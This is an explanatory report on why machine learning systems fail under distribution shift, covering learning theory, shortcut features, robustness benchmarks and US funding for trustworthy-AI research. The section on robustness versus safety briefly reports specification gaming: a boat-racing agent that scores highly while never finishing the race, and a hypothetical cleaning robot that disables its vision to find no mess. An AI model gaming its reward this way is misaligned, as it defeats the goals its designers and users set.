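# Robustness research in machine learning: why systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, what is done about it, and its share of public funding

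## What robustness research is and what it tries to achieve

Robustness research studies how well machine learning systems keep performing when their inputs change. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that somebody wrote, a machine learning system learns its task from examples. It can do very well on inputs that resemble those examples but very badly on others.

For example, *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) trained MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network, to identify leaf diseases using photographs from PlantVillage, a public collection that mostly shows leaves under controlled conditions, often on clean backgrounds. The network was right on 99.77 percent of PlantVillage photographs not used in training, but on only 28.57 percent (72 of 252) of photographs from PlantDoc, a set taken in real fields with clutter and uneven light.

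Drops in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs occur across many kinds of data and models, and can occur even when a model is highly accurate on familiar inputs. The remedies researchers have tested recover part of the lost accuracy in some settings. The main public funder of AI research in the United States has put a small share of its AI funding into robustness research.

A likely explanation for the leaf result is that the network relied on a shortcut, in this case a background that happens to predict the answer in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the disease. Ho-Lam and Nguyen applied Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the parts of an image that weigh most in a network's output, and the marks fell mostly on the background, even where the answer was right. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes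 and Salathé, 2016) had already reported the problem, with accuracy falling from 99.35 percent on PlantVillage to about 31 percent on pictures from outside the collection.

### Training, testing and the iid assumption

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (this version of MobileNetV2 has about 2.3 million) until its labels match the ones people gave to the training examples. Matching those labels proves little, because a network could memorise the examples, so researchers set some data aside. Ho-Lam and Nguyen used 38,013 of their 54,305 images for training, 8,146 for choosing between settings, and the remaining 8,146 as the test set, which plays no part in training. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly.

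A test set is a guide to later performance only under an assumption. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, and P(x, y) for the probability that the source of the data produces that pair. The iid assumption (independent and identically distributed) holds that every example, in training and in use, comes from the same P, and that each draw leaves the others unaffected. What a user cares about is the true risk,

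R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)],

the average loss of the model f over everything the source could produce, where L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows P. The test set supplies an estimate, the average of L over its n examples, and under the iid assumption that estimate closes in on R(f) as n grows.

The leaf test gave a precise estimate of accuracy on laboratory photographs, but farmers don't take photographs under laboratory conditions. An accuracy of 99.77 percent on 8,146 images means about 19 mistakes, and ordinary sampling theory puts the margin of error near 0.1 percentage points. The estimate for field photographs is less precise, with a margin of five or six points on 252 images, but that is far too small to explain the 71-point gap between the two.

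Independence can also fail. If training and test images overlap, a model gets credit for remembering images it has already seen. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) merged several public leaf collections and had to correct a small overlap between the training and test portions, under 6.5 percent of the images.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Policy documents often call such settings "non-iid", but the term is imprecise because data can violate the iid assumption in other ways.

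Mooraj and colleagues tested the effect in both directions. They labelled images of 65 crop-and-disease pairs as laboratory or field, and scored models from 0 to 100 by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over classes. After training on laboratory images alone, ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 96.7 on laboratory images and 4.3 on field images. Random guessing scored 1.9. After training on field images alone, it scored 73.2 in the field and 13.4 in the laboratory, so the difficulty of field images cannot fully explain the gap. Some pairs had few images from one of the settings, which may account for part of it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model already trained on images and text together, dropped less, from 94.1 in the laboratory to 24.6 in the field. When trained on leaf images from both settings, it scored 78.4 in the field.

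Distribution shift mostly has ordinary causes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) mentions biased collection of training data, changes in the environment after training, new ways of recording the same things, and things that appeared in no training example. Researchers classify the resulting shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) has changed.

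In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct label for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned from dogs on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, which it should still label "dog".

Label shift is a change in P(y), how common each answer is, while P(x|y), what the inputs for each answer look like, stays the same. Suppose 90 percent of people with flu have a fever and 10 percent of other patients do. In winter, when 30 percent of a clinic's patients have flu, 79 percent of feverish patients have it. In summer, when only 2 percent of patients have flu, about 16 percent of feverish patients do. A rule learned in winter that fever means flu would usually be wrong in summer, although the symptoms of flu haven't changed.

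Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. A model that forecasts electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity can go wrong once many homes have solar panels, because the same conditions now lead to a different demand on the grid. Tamang and colleagues also count new classes as concept shift, such as when a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat" is shown a fox, so that both answers are wrong. The fox is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data.

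Real cases mix these kinds of change. The PlantDoc test changed the backgrounds and the light, and it covered only 27 of the 38 PlantVillage classes, so the frequencies of the answers changed too.

The distinction matters because each kind of shift permits a different repair. If a clinic knows the summer flu rate, it can redo the arithmetic above. For covariate shift, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes importance weighting, which counts each training example p\*(x)/p₀(x) times, where p₀ is the training distribution and p\* the new one. The method breaks down when the two distributions are far apart. If half of all field photographs look a certain way and only one laboratory photograph in 10,000 does, each of those laboratory photographs counts 5,000 times, and in a training set of 38,013 about four pictures would dominate the result. A deeper difficulty,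 which the paper also raises, is that nobody can check that P(y|x) has stayed the same without correct labels from the new setting, which are usually missing.

All of this concerns accidents, whereas an adversarial input is one that somebody chose on purpose to make a system err, such as malware rewritten to slip past a detector. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep its predictions reliable under specified changes to its inputs, which covers both cases. Their non-adversarial changes include sensor noise, image compression, weather and gradual drift over time. Under this definition, a model is robust only to particular changes, so one that is robust to blur may still fail in fog or against an attacker.

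### The aims of the field

The most obvious aim is to keep performance up under shift: to move the leaf classifier's 28.57 percent closer to its 99.77.

Robustness research also aims to avoid catastrophic errors, which average performance can hide. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with stop signs. A car should recognize a sign that hangs at an angle or sits behind a branch, but ignore one that appears on a shirt or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is rare, so an error has almost no effect on an accuracy score, even though it can kill someone. The paper's example outside driving is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and then to one another, erasing about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

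Researchers also try to identify failure modes, which are describable kinds of input or situation in which a system reliably goes wrong. A buyer can act on knowing that a system fails on leaves photographed in the field, but not on knowing only that it is wrong 0.23 percent of the time.

The remaining aim is to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy speech while reporting high confidence. They asked that a model facing unfamiliar inputs signal when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or call in a person. Such a detector must catch most unfamiliar inputs and raise few false alarms, or its operators will ignore it. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag pure random noise as unusual.

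Progress on one aim does not necessarily bring progress on another. A leaf classifier that stayed at 28.57 percent accuracy on field photographs but flagged nearly all of them as unfamiliar would be of little use to a farmer but would also do little harm.

### Where robustness and safety part

Researchers often use "robustness" and "safety" together, and grant categories combine them. But the two research agendas that did much to define the field, published in 2016 and 2021, treat robustness as one part of safety.

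Amodei and colleagues defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems, and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might use methods it learned in an office when cleaning a factory floor, where they are dangerous, a problem known as distribution shift. It might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out new strategies, or throw away something valuable because its owners cannot check every decision. The robot might also knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. These last two failures occur because the designer gave the robot the wrong objective, which does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

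Robustness does not correct a wrongly specified goal, and can make the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an agent that learned a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. The agent scored highly by driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the race. If it could do this on every course and in all weather, it would be very robust by the definition of Owotogbe and colleagues, with the score as the measure of performance, even though it was pursuing the wrong goal.

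A system can also be safe without being very robust. A machine that halts whenever anything looks unfamiliar performs badly on inputs unlike its training data, but it may never hurt anyone. Plenty of robustness research, such as work on better photo tagging, has little to do with danger.

The fields overlap where a shift changes what a system pursues. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that uses a credit card correctly but books a flight to the wrong city. The fields also overlap when the objective is itself a trained model. An agent that maximises such a model's score has an incentive to find inputs on which the score is wrong, much as an attacker would, so the scoring model has to be robust for the agent to be safe. The boundary between the fields depends partly on how researchers classify problems. Amodei and colleagues counted the detection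 of unfamiliar inputs as part of robustness to shift. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under a separate heading, monitoring, alongside robustness, alignment (building systems that pursue human values) and systemic safety (making the surroundings in which systems operate secure and sound).

### Trustworthy AI and its four areas

US government documents place both subjects under the label "trustworthy AI". The standard definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Robustness comes under validity and reliability, and is defined as the ability to "maintain its level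 of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that a robust system should limit harm to people in unexpected settings, so robustness also overlaps with safety. Adversarial examples come under security.

Researchers do not all follow this usage. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the titles and abstracts of highly cited papers from 2021 and found that most used "robustness" in NIST's sense. A significant minority used "safety" and "security" differently, to describe AI that makes some other system safer. NIST's definition may also change. The agency is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which lists the seven characteristics, after a White House plan of July 2025 told it to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

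Analysts of research funding usually use fewer categories and group robustness with safety. Interpretability research develops ways to understand why a model gives the output it does. Fairness research tries to stop models from reproducing or worsening the biases in their training data. Privacy research looks for ways to train and use models without exposing the personal information in that data.

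*Trust Issues*, a 2023 analysis of grants by the Federation of American Scientists, set out to measure the US National Science Foundation's funding for these four areas. From a hand-sorted sample of grant abstracts, it estimated that robustness and safety together received about 6 percent of the AI research funds of the foundation's computing directorate (CISE) in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The category included work on distribution shift, adversarial inputs, catastrophic failure and the search for failure modes. Research on badly chosen goals, the problem in the boat-race example, fits that description only loosely.

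## Theory: why accuracy on familiar data does not carry over

The leaf network was right on 99.77 percent of laboratory photographs, and that measurement was sound. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when performance on known examples predicts performance on new ones, explains why such a figure can be reliable for one source of data and useless for another. It also identifies the extra assumptions under which the figure would hold for the new source. The most important of these are hard or impossible to check without labelled data from the new setting.

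### The guarantee under iid data

A classifier's measured error, the average of its 0-or-1 losses on n test examples, estimates its true error, the risk R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value:

Pr(|measured error − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 test examples, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples. *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, gives figures for the one-sided version, which limits only how far the true error can exceed the measured one. Its margins are 12 points for 100 examples and 4 points for 1,000.

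The inequality can be applied without knowing anything about the task or the model, so a network with billions of parameters gets the same margin as a rule with one. This generality makes the margin somewhat wider than necessary. For the 8,146 laboratory leaf photographs it is 1.5 points, whereas the usual approximation, which takes into account how rarely the network erred, gives about 0.1.

One of the guarantee's two conditions is that nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. *Generalization in Classification*, a textbook chapter, warns that researchers often break this condition by scoring one model after another on the same test set. If a team fixes 20 classifiers in advance and tests them all on 10,000 examples, the margin of error that covers all of them at once is 1.8 percentage points, and for 1,000 classifiers it is 2.3. In theory, the guarantee is much weaker when each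 model is designed using the previous one's score, though the chapter adds that these worst cases may be too pessimistic for practice.

The other condition is that the test examples and the later inputs come from the same source, and distribution shift violates it. R₀(f) is the expected error on the source of the test set, and R\*(f) is the expected error in use. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the measured error and R₀(f) with high probability, and the iid assumption implies that R₀(f) = R\*(f). When the source changes, the inequality still holds for R₀(f), but R\*(f) may be different. Testing on more laboratory photographs would then make the estimate of R₀(f) more precise without providing any information about R\*(f).

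### Reweighting the old data

Sometimes the old data are enough to work out the new error. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Suppose that 90 percent of a model's training and test images show day and 10 percent show night, and that it errs on 2 percent of day images and 20 percent of night images. The measured error is

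0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent.

If the model then works half by day and half by night, its error is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 percent.

The model hasn't changed, and neither has its error on either kind of image. Only the mix has changed.

Importance weighting recovers the 11 percent from the old test set. With the weights p\*(x)/p₀(x), a day image counts 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 times and a night image 0.5/0.1 = 5 times:

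0.9 × 5/9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 11 percent.

This works because the old frequency p₀ cancels, leaving an average over the new distribution. The method requires covariate shift. This simplified version has only two weights, so it also requires the night images encountered in use to resemble those in the test set.

The weighted estimate is less precise. With 10,000 test images, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points for the 3.8 percent and about 1.4 points for the 11 percent, because most of the uncertainty now comes from roughly 1,000 night images. If night made up only 0.1 percent of the old data, about ten images would each count 500 times and the margin would be around 14 points, larger than the estimate itself. If night never appeared, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. The old data could then show only that the new error lies between 1 percent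 (no errors at night) and 51 percent (nothing but errors at night). *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) states that, in general, every input that can occur in use must have at least some minimum density in the training data, and that a smaller minimum makes the estimate noisier.

Shai Ben-David, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, covers a cruder guarantee that needs less information in his overview of the field, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012). If labels stay the same and no input is more than k times as common in use as in training, the new error is at most k times the old one. In the example k is 5, so the error can't exceed 5 × 3.8 = 19 percent. The guarantee is useless when k is large. With the 5,000-fold difference imagined earlier for leaf photographs, even the network's 0.23 percent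 error would give a limit above 1,000 percent.

The weights are hard to find. Day and night images are easy to count, but almost every photograph is unique, so counting can't show how often each one occurs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* explains that the obvious method, estimating the old and new densities separately and dividing one by the other, tends to perform poorly because density estimation is hard.

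Training can also use weights to fit the model to the inputs it will receive. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) derived such weights and showed that unweighted fitting is the best choice in large samples if the family of models contains the true relation between inputs and labels. Suppose the truth is y = x² and all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line there is y = x − 1/6, which predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the truth is 4. Fitting y = ax² to the same inputs without weights gives a = 1, which is also correct at x = 2. Weighting could help the straight line if some training inputs lay near 2.

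*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a modern version of this result, a 2024 theorem that ordinary training adapts to covariate shift "for free". The extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, multiplied by a factor that is large when the training data carry little information about the parameters that matter in use. The theorem assumes a correctly specified model, which is a strong assumption for an image classifier.

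### A bound that allows the labels to change

Importance weighting depends on labels staying the same and on the old data covering the new. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that needs neither condition. It applies to tasks with two labels and to a fixed class H of models, such as all straight-line boundaries. For every model f in H,

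R\*(f) ≤ R₀(f) + D + λ.

R₀(f) is the model's error on the familiar source, which an ordinary test set measures.

D measures how different the two sets of inputs are, based on disagreements between models in H. Any two models disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and D is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs. It doesn't depend on the correct labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from both settings. A closely related distance can be approximated by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the distance.

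λ is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single model in H achieves. It is small if one rule suits both settings and large if none does.

To prove the bound, let g be the model that achieves λ. On a new input, f can be wrong only if g is wrong or f and g disagree, so R\*(f) is at most R\*(g) plus the rate at which f and g disagree on new inputs. They disagree on new inputs at a rate at most D higher than on old inputs. On old inputs, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R₀(f) + R₀(g). So R\*(f) is at most R₀(f) + D + R₀(g) + R\*(g), and the last two terms sum to λ.

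Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting, because R\*(g) is the rate at which g's predictions there differ from the correct labels. Unlabelled inputs provide no information about this rate, however many there are. Anyone with enough labels to estimate λ could use them to measure R\*(f) directly and would hardly need the bound.

In the day-and-night example, the bound is loose. If H contains two models that agree by day and disagree on every night image, D is 0.5 − 0.1 = 40 points. If H also contains a model with 1 percent error in both conditions, λ is at most 2 points. The bound is then 3.8 + 40 + 2 = 45.8 percent, while the true error is 11 percent and the frequency ratio gives a limit of 19 percent.

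Estimating D from samples makes the bound looser still. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add a term for sampling error that depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine input features has a VC dimension of 10. Even for this small model, the extra term is about 57 points with 10,000 unlabelled examples from each setting, and about 7 with a million. Neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. *Generalization in Classification* notes that guarantees of this type can require trillions of examples for deep networks that do well in practice with thousands. A bound too loose to be useful is therefore not evidence that a model will fail.

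D and λ are the same for every model in the class H, so the bound ranks these models only by their error on familiar data. It cannot help anyone choose between two models in H with the same error on that data.

Johansson and colleagues built an example in which two models are equally accurate in training but only one works in use. Each input has two numbers between −1 and 1, and the correct label depends only on whether the second is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the training data and the same sign in use. A model that uses only the second number makes no errors in training or in use. A model that uses only the first can also be perfect in training, by predicting the opposite of its sign, but it is then wrong on every input in use. This is an extreme case of underspecification, in which training does not determine which of several equally accurate models to prefer.

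Each number on its own has the same distribution in both settings. For the class of models that read only the first number, R₀(f) and D can therefore both be zero, and λ, which is 1, accounts for the entire failure. Neither the labelled training data nor any amount of unlabelled new data can be used to tell the perfect model from the useless one. Johansson and colleagues used the example to criticize training methods that are meant to make the model represent old and new inputs similarly, because these methods can shrink D while λ grows undetected.

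### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learner can escape these limits in general by making better use of the unlabelled new inputs. They examined three assumptions: that labels follow the same rule in both settings (covariate shift), that the inputs look similar (small D), and that one model does well in both (small λ). Similar inputs and a good joint model are together enough for learning to succeed, as the bound implies, but covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough.

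Their simplest example uses points spaced one hundredth apart on a line between 0 and 1. The training inputs are the odd hundredths, all with the label 0, and the new inputs are the even hundredths. Any interval contains nearly equal shares of the two groups, so a classifier that cuts the line at one point can hardly separate them. Covariate shift holds automatically, because no input occurs in both groups. The even hundredths may all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and everything the learner receives is compatible with both possibilities.

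Whatever the learner outputs, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100 percent, so it does no better than random guessing under at least one of them. For every learning algorithm and sample size, the theorem guarantees that some labelling exists for which the error is at least 50 percent with probability at least one half.

The example is contrived, both because its labels alternate with every hundredth and because its training inputs never recur in the test data. The paper answers the second objection by noting that giving every point a very small chance of appearing in the training data would not change the result in substance. The example is also realistic in one respect. When the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input almost never appears in both the training and test data, so the covariate shift assumption allows practically any labels.

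Reweighting can also make a classifier worse. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have the label 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The classifier must output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, with an error of 10 percent. Now suppose all new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The ordinary classifier labels them all 0, so it is always wrong if their true label is 1 and always right if it is 0. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1, which reverses both results. As described, the case where the true label is 0 violates the covariate shift assumption, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues avoid this in their proof by interleaving old and new points as before.

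Stronger assumptions make learning possible in principle, but sometimes only with an absurdly large number of examples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, assumes that labels follow the same rule in training and in use, that no input is more than twice as common in use as in training, and that the learner knows a very simple class (VC dimension 1) containing a perfect model for the new setting. Even so, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs, N, grows. In the version that Ben-David presents, a learner that must reach 10 percent error nine times out of ten needs at least √(0.6N) examples in the worst case. For black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, that is more than 10⁶⁰. With iid data, a class that simple needs only a modest number of examples, whatever N is.

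Accuracy sometimes carries over in real systems, so real tasks must have some structure that these worst cases lack. One plausible candidate is that similar inputs tend to have the same label, and that the boundaries between labels run through regions where few inputs fall. Ben-David and his co-workers assumed this, along with covariate shift and a limit on the frequency ratio, and proved a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example.

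The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of measurements per input grows. With nine measurements, halving the part of the error limit that depends on sample size takes 1,024 times as many examples, and that factor doubles with each additional measurement. A photograph has many thousands of measurements. Ben-David's overview ends with a list of open questions, including which assumptions make sense in practice.

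### A shortcut in numbers

The impossibility proofs rely on tasks built to defeat the learner, but ordinary data can produce a failure almost as large. Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common labels and sees two features. One is the true feature, such as the shape of a spot on a leaf, and it matches the label 80 percent of the time everywhere. The other is the background, which matches the label 95 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in use. For a given label, the two features err independently. The possible cases then have these frequencies:

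| True feature | Background | Training (%) | Use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 76 | 8 |
| Does not match | Matches | 19 | 2 |
| Matches | Does not match | 4 | 72 |
| Does not match | Does not match | 1 | 18 |

In the training data, the background is right in 19 of the 23 cases where it disagrees with the true feature, and in 76 of the 77 where they agree. The best possible predictor on iid data therefore always follows the background and ignores the true feature, which makes it right 95 percent of the time. After deployment its accuracy falls to 10 percent, while a predictor that followed the true feature would have stayed at 80 percent.

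The background really does predict the label in the training source, and it would do so in a fresh test set from that source too. This differs from overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of a particular sample. More training data would only make the preference for the background more certain. Tamang and colleagues describe the same tendency in trained models, where minimising training error often leads to reliance on spurious features at the expense of features causally related to the label.

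Importance weighting gives the wrong answer here, even though all four combinations occur in both settings. The features disagree in 23 percent of training cases and 74 percent of cases in use, so the method gives the disagreements more weight. But it assumes that the background is still right in 19 out of 23 disagreements, when in use it is right in only 2 out of 74. The method therefore estimates 87 percent accuracy for the background rule and 39 percent for the true-feature rule, while their actual accuracies are 10 and 80 percent.

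The error is to assume covariate shift, because the probability of each label given what the classifier can see has changed. If a photograph showed the true feature clearly enough to determine the label, the background could change without affecting that probability, which is why surveys often discuss shortcuts under covariate shift. Here the true feature leaves the label uncertain, so a change in how reliably the background indicates the label is a concept shift.

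The Ben-David bound is still correct but doesn't help choose between the two rules. The bound is lower for the background rule, which fails in the new setting, because that rule has the lower training error. If H contains just these two rules, D is 74 − 23 = 51 points. λ is 40 points, because the true-feature rule has 20 percent error in each setting. For the background rule the bound is 5 + 51 + 40 = 96 percent, close to its actual error of 90. For the true-feature rule it is 20 + 51 + 40 = 111 percent, although that rule's actual error is 20.

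### Guarantees for a stated range of change

None of this mathematics can prove from familiar data alone that a model will work elsewhere, but it can show what follows if the change stays within stated limits. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on wireless systems, includes such limits in its definition of robustness. The definition starts with an uncertainty set, the collection of conditions that might occur. A design is robust if its loss stays below a chosen threshold for every condition in the set, and if small changes in conditions change the loss only slightly.

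In the shortcut example, this approach selects the true feature if the background may match the label anywhere from 10 to 95 percent of the time, because the worst-case error is then 90 percent for the background rule and 20 percent for the true-feature rule. That choice lowers accuracy on familiar data by 15 points. If the background always matches the label between 85 and 95 percent of the time, the background rule's worst-case error is only 15 percent, so it is the better choice. The right range can't be determined from the training data alone. It depends on how the pictures were taken and where people will use the system.

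Safety engineers likewise make their safety claims relative to an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold once the system leaves that domain, and that in complex surroundings it is hard to tell when it has. A system can also meet unfamiliar inputs inside the domain. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the model may still not have learned it.

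Labels from the new setting remove much of the difficulty, and a small number can expose a large failure. With 100 labelled examples drawn at random from the new setting, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 15 points for both rules in the shortcut example at once, well below the 70-point gap between them in that setting. That margin is too wide to detect a drop of a few points, and the result applies only while the new setting stays the same.

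## Benchmark tests: how far accuracy falls on shifted data

A robustness benchmark is a public collection of labelled examples from a new setting, which can expose failures that do not show up on familiar data. Researchers score a trained model, without changing it, on an ordinary test set and on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The drop in accuracy is the difference between the two scores.

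A drop in accuracy on new data measures the effect of the shift only if the new data are not harder in themselves. *WILDS* (2020), which presents a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, gives the example of software that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. A model trained on European fields might therefore do badly on North American ones even if it had trained on North American fields as well. For a fairer comparison, researchers can include some of the new data in a second model's training, then test both models on the rest.

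Training a model on the groups where it does badly can help show whether distribution shift is the cause. The WILDS team trained models to predict whether a person stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training them specifically on those groups and locations didn't reduce the disparities. The team concluded that the disparities were caused by noisier data for those groups and locations, possibly because of biased policing, rather than by distribution shift.

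### A rebuilt ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and for most of the 2010s it was the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for it and tried to avoid introducing any shift. They took photographs from Flickr, the website ImageNet's creators had used, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. They also paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed each category, with instructions modelled on the originals. Existing models' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images than on the original test set.

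| Model | Original test set (%) | Rebuilt test set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

The same exercise with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, produced drops of 3 to 15 points.

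Chance can't explain losses of this size, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. Each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the rebuilt one, and for CIFAR-10 the gain was about 1.7 points. This is evidence against a more worrying explanation, that researchers had overfitted their models to the original test sets by scoring model after model on them for years. If they had, the newest models should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues point out that the results would still fit overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

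They suspected instead that small differences in how people select images greatly affect accuracy. For each image they recorded a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. They then assembled two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, and checked the labels in these as well as in the main rebuilt set. On the set of images that workers picked most often, with an average frequency of 0.93, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Models scored 3.2 points lower than on the original test on a set with an average of 0.85, and 11.8 points lower on the main rebuilt set, which had an average of 0.73.

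Changing how clear-cut a picture must be therefore shifted accuracy by 14 points. This doesn't fully explain the drop, though. The original test images had an average frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the rebuilt set should have been very slightly easier. The frequencies are also rough, because as few as ten workers judged each image. On CIFAR-10, the average human score was about the same on both sets, so whatever made the new images harder for the models did not have the same effect on people.

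### Artificial corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that damages existing images in precisely specified ways, so the nature of the shift is known, unlike in a rebuilt test set. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how models handle damage they have not seen.

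Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average would let the harsher corruptions dominate. The benchmark therefore divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c,

CE(c) = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

The average over the 15 corruptions, in percent, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

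ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made about 23 percent fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 45 percent fewer errors (23.9 percent of images against 43.5). A second version of the score subtracts each model's clean error first, to measure only how much the corruptions reduce accuracy. On that version ResNet-50, though several years newer, scored 105, so it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet to corruptions such as bad weather and noise. Some larger networks lost less, and the best of them, ResNeXt-101, scored 80.1.

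### From three hospitals to a fifth

The shift in the WILDS pathology data occurred naturally. Five Dutch hospitals each supplied ten slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, and the benchmark divides the slides into about 450,000 small square patches. A model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Half of the patches do, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

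The team trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on patches from three of the hospitals. They did this ten times, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. The networks averaged 93.2 percent accuracy on other patches from the same three hospitals, 84.9 percent at the fourth hospital, and 70.3 percent at the fifth, which the team had picked for the test because its slides looked the most different.

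To find out whether the fifth hospital's slides were harder, the team moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0 to 82.9 percent. Adding one slide recovered more than half of the loss, so most of the drop came from the slides being unfamiliar.

The drop in accuracy is probably due to colour. Laboratories stain tissue to make the cells visible, and the shades differ between hospitals. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) compared the colours of tumour and normal patches from the training hospitals and found that a simple cut-off on average colour helps to separate them. A network can rely on that cut-off, but the cut-off stops working when another laboratory's stain shifts all the colours. The hospitals also treat patients at different stages of cancer, which changes the cells themselves.

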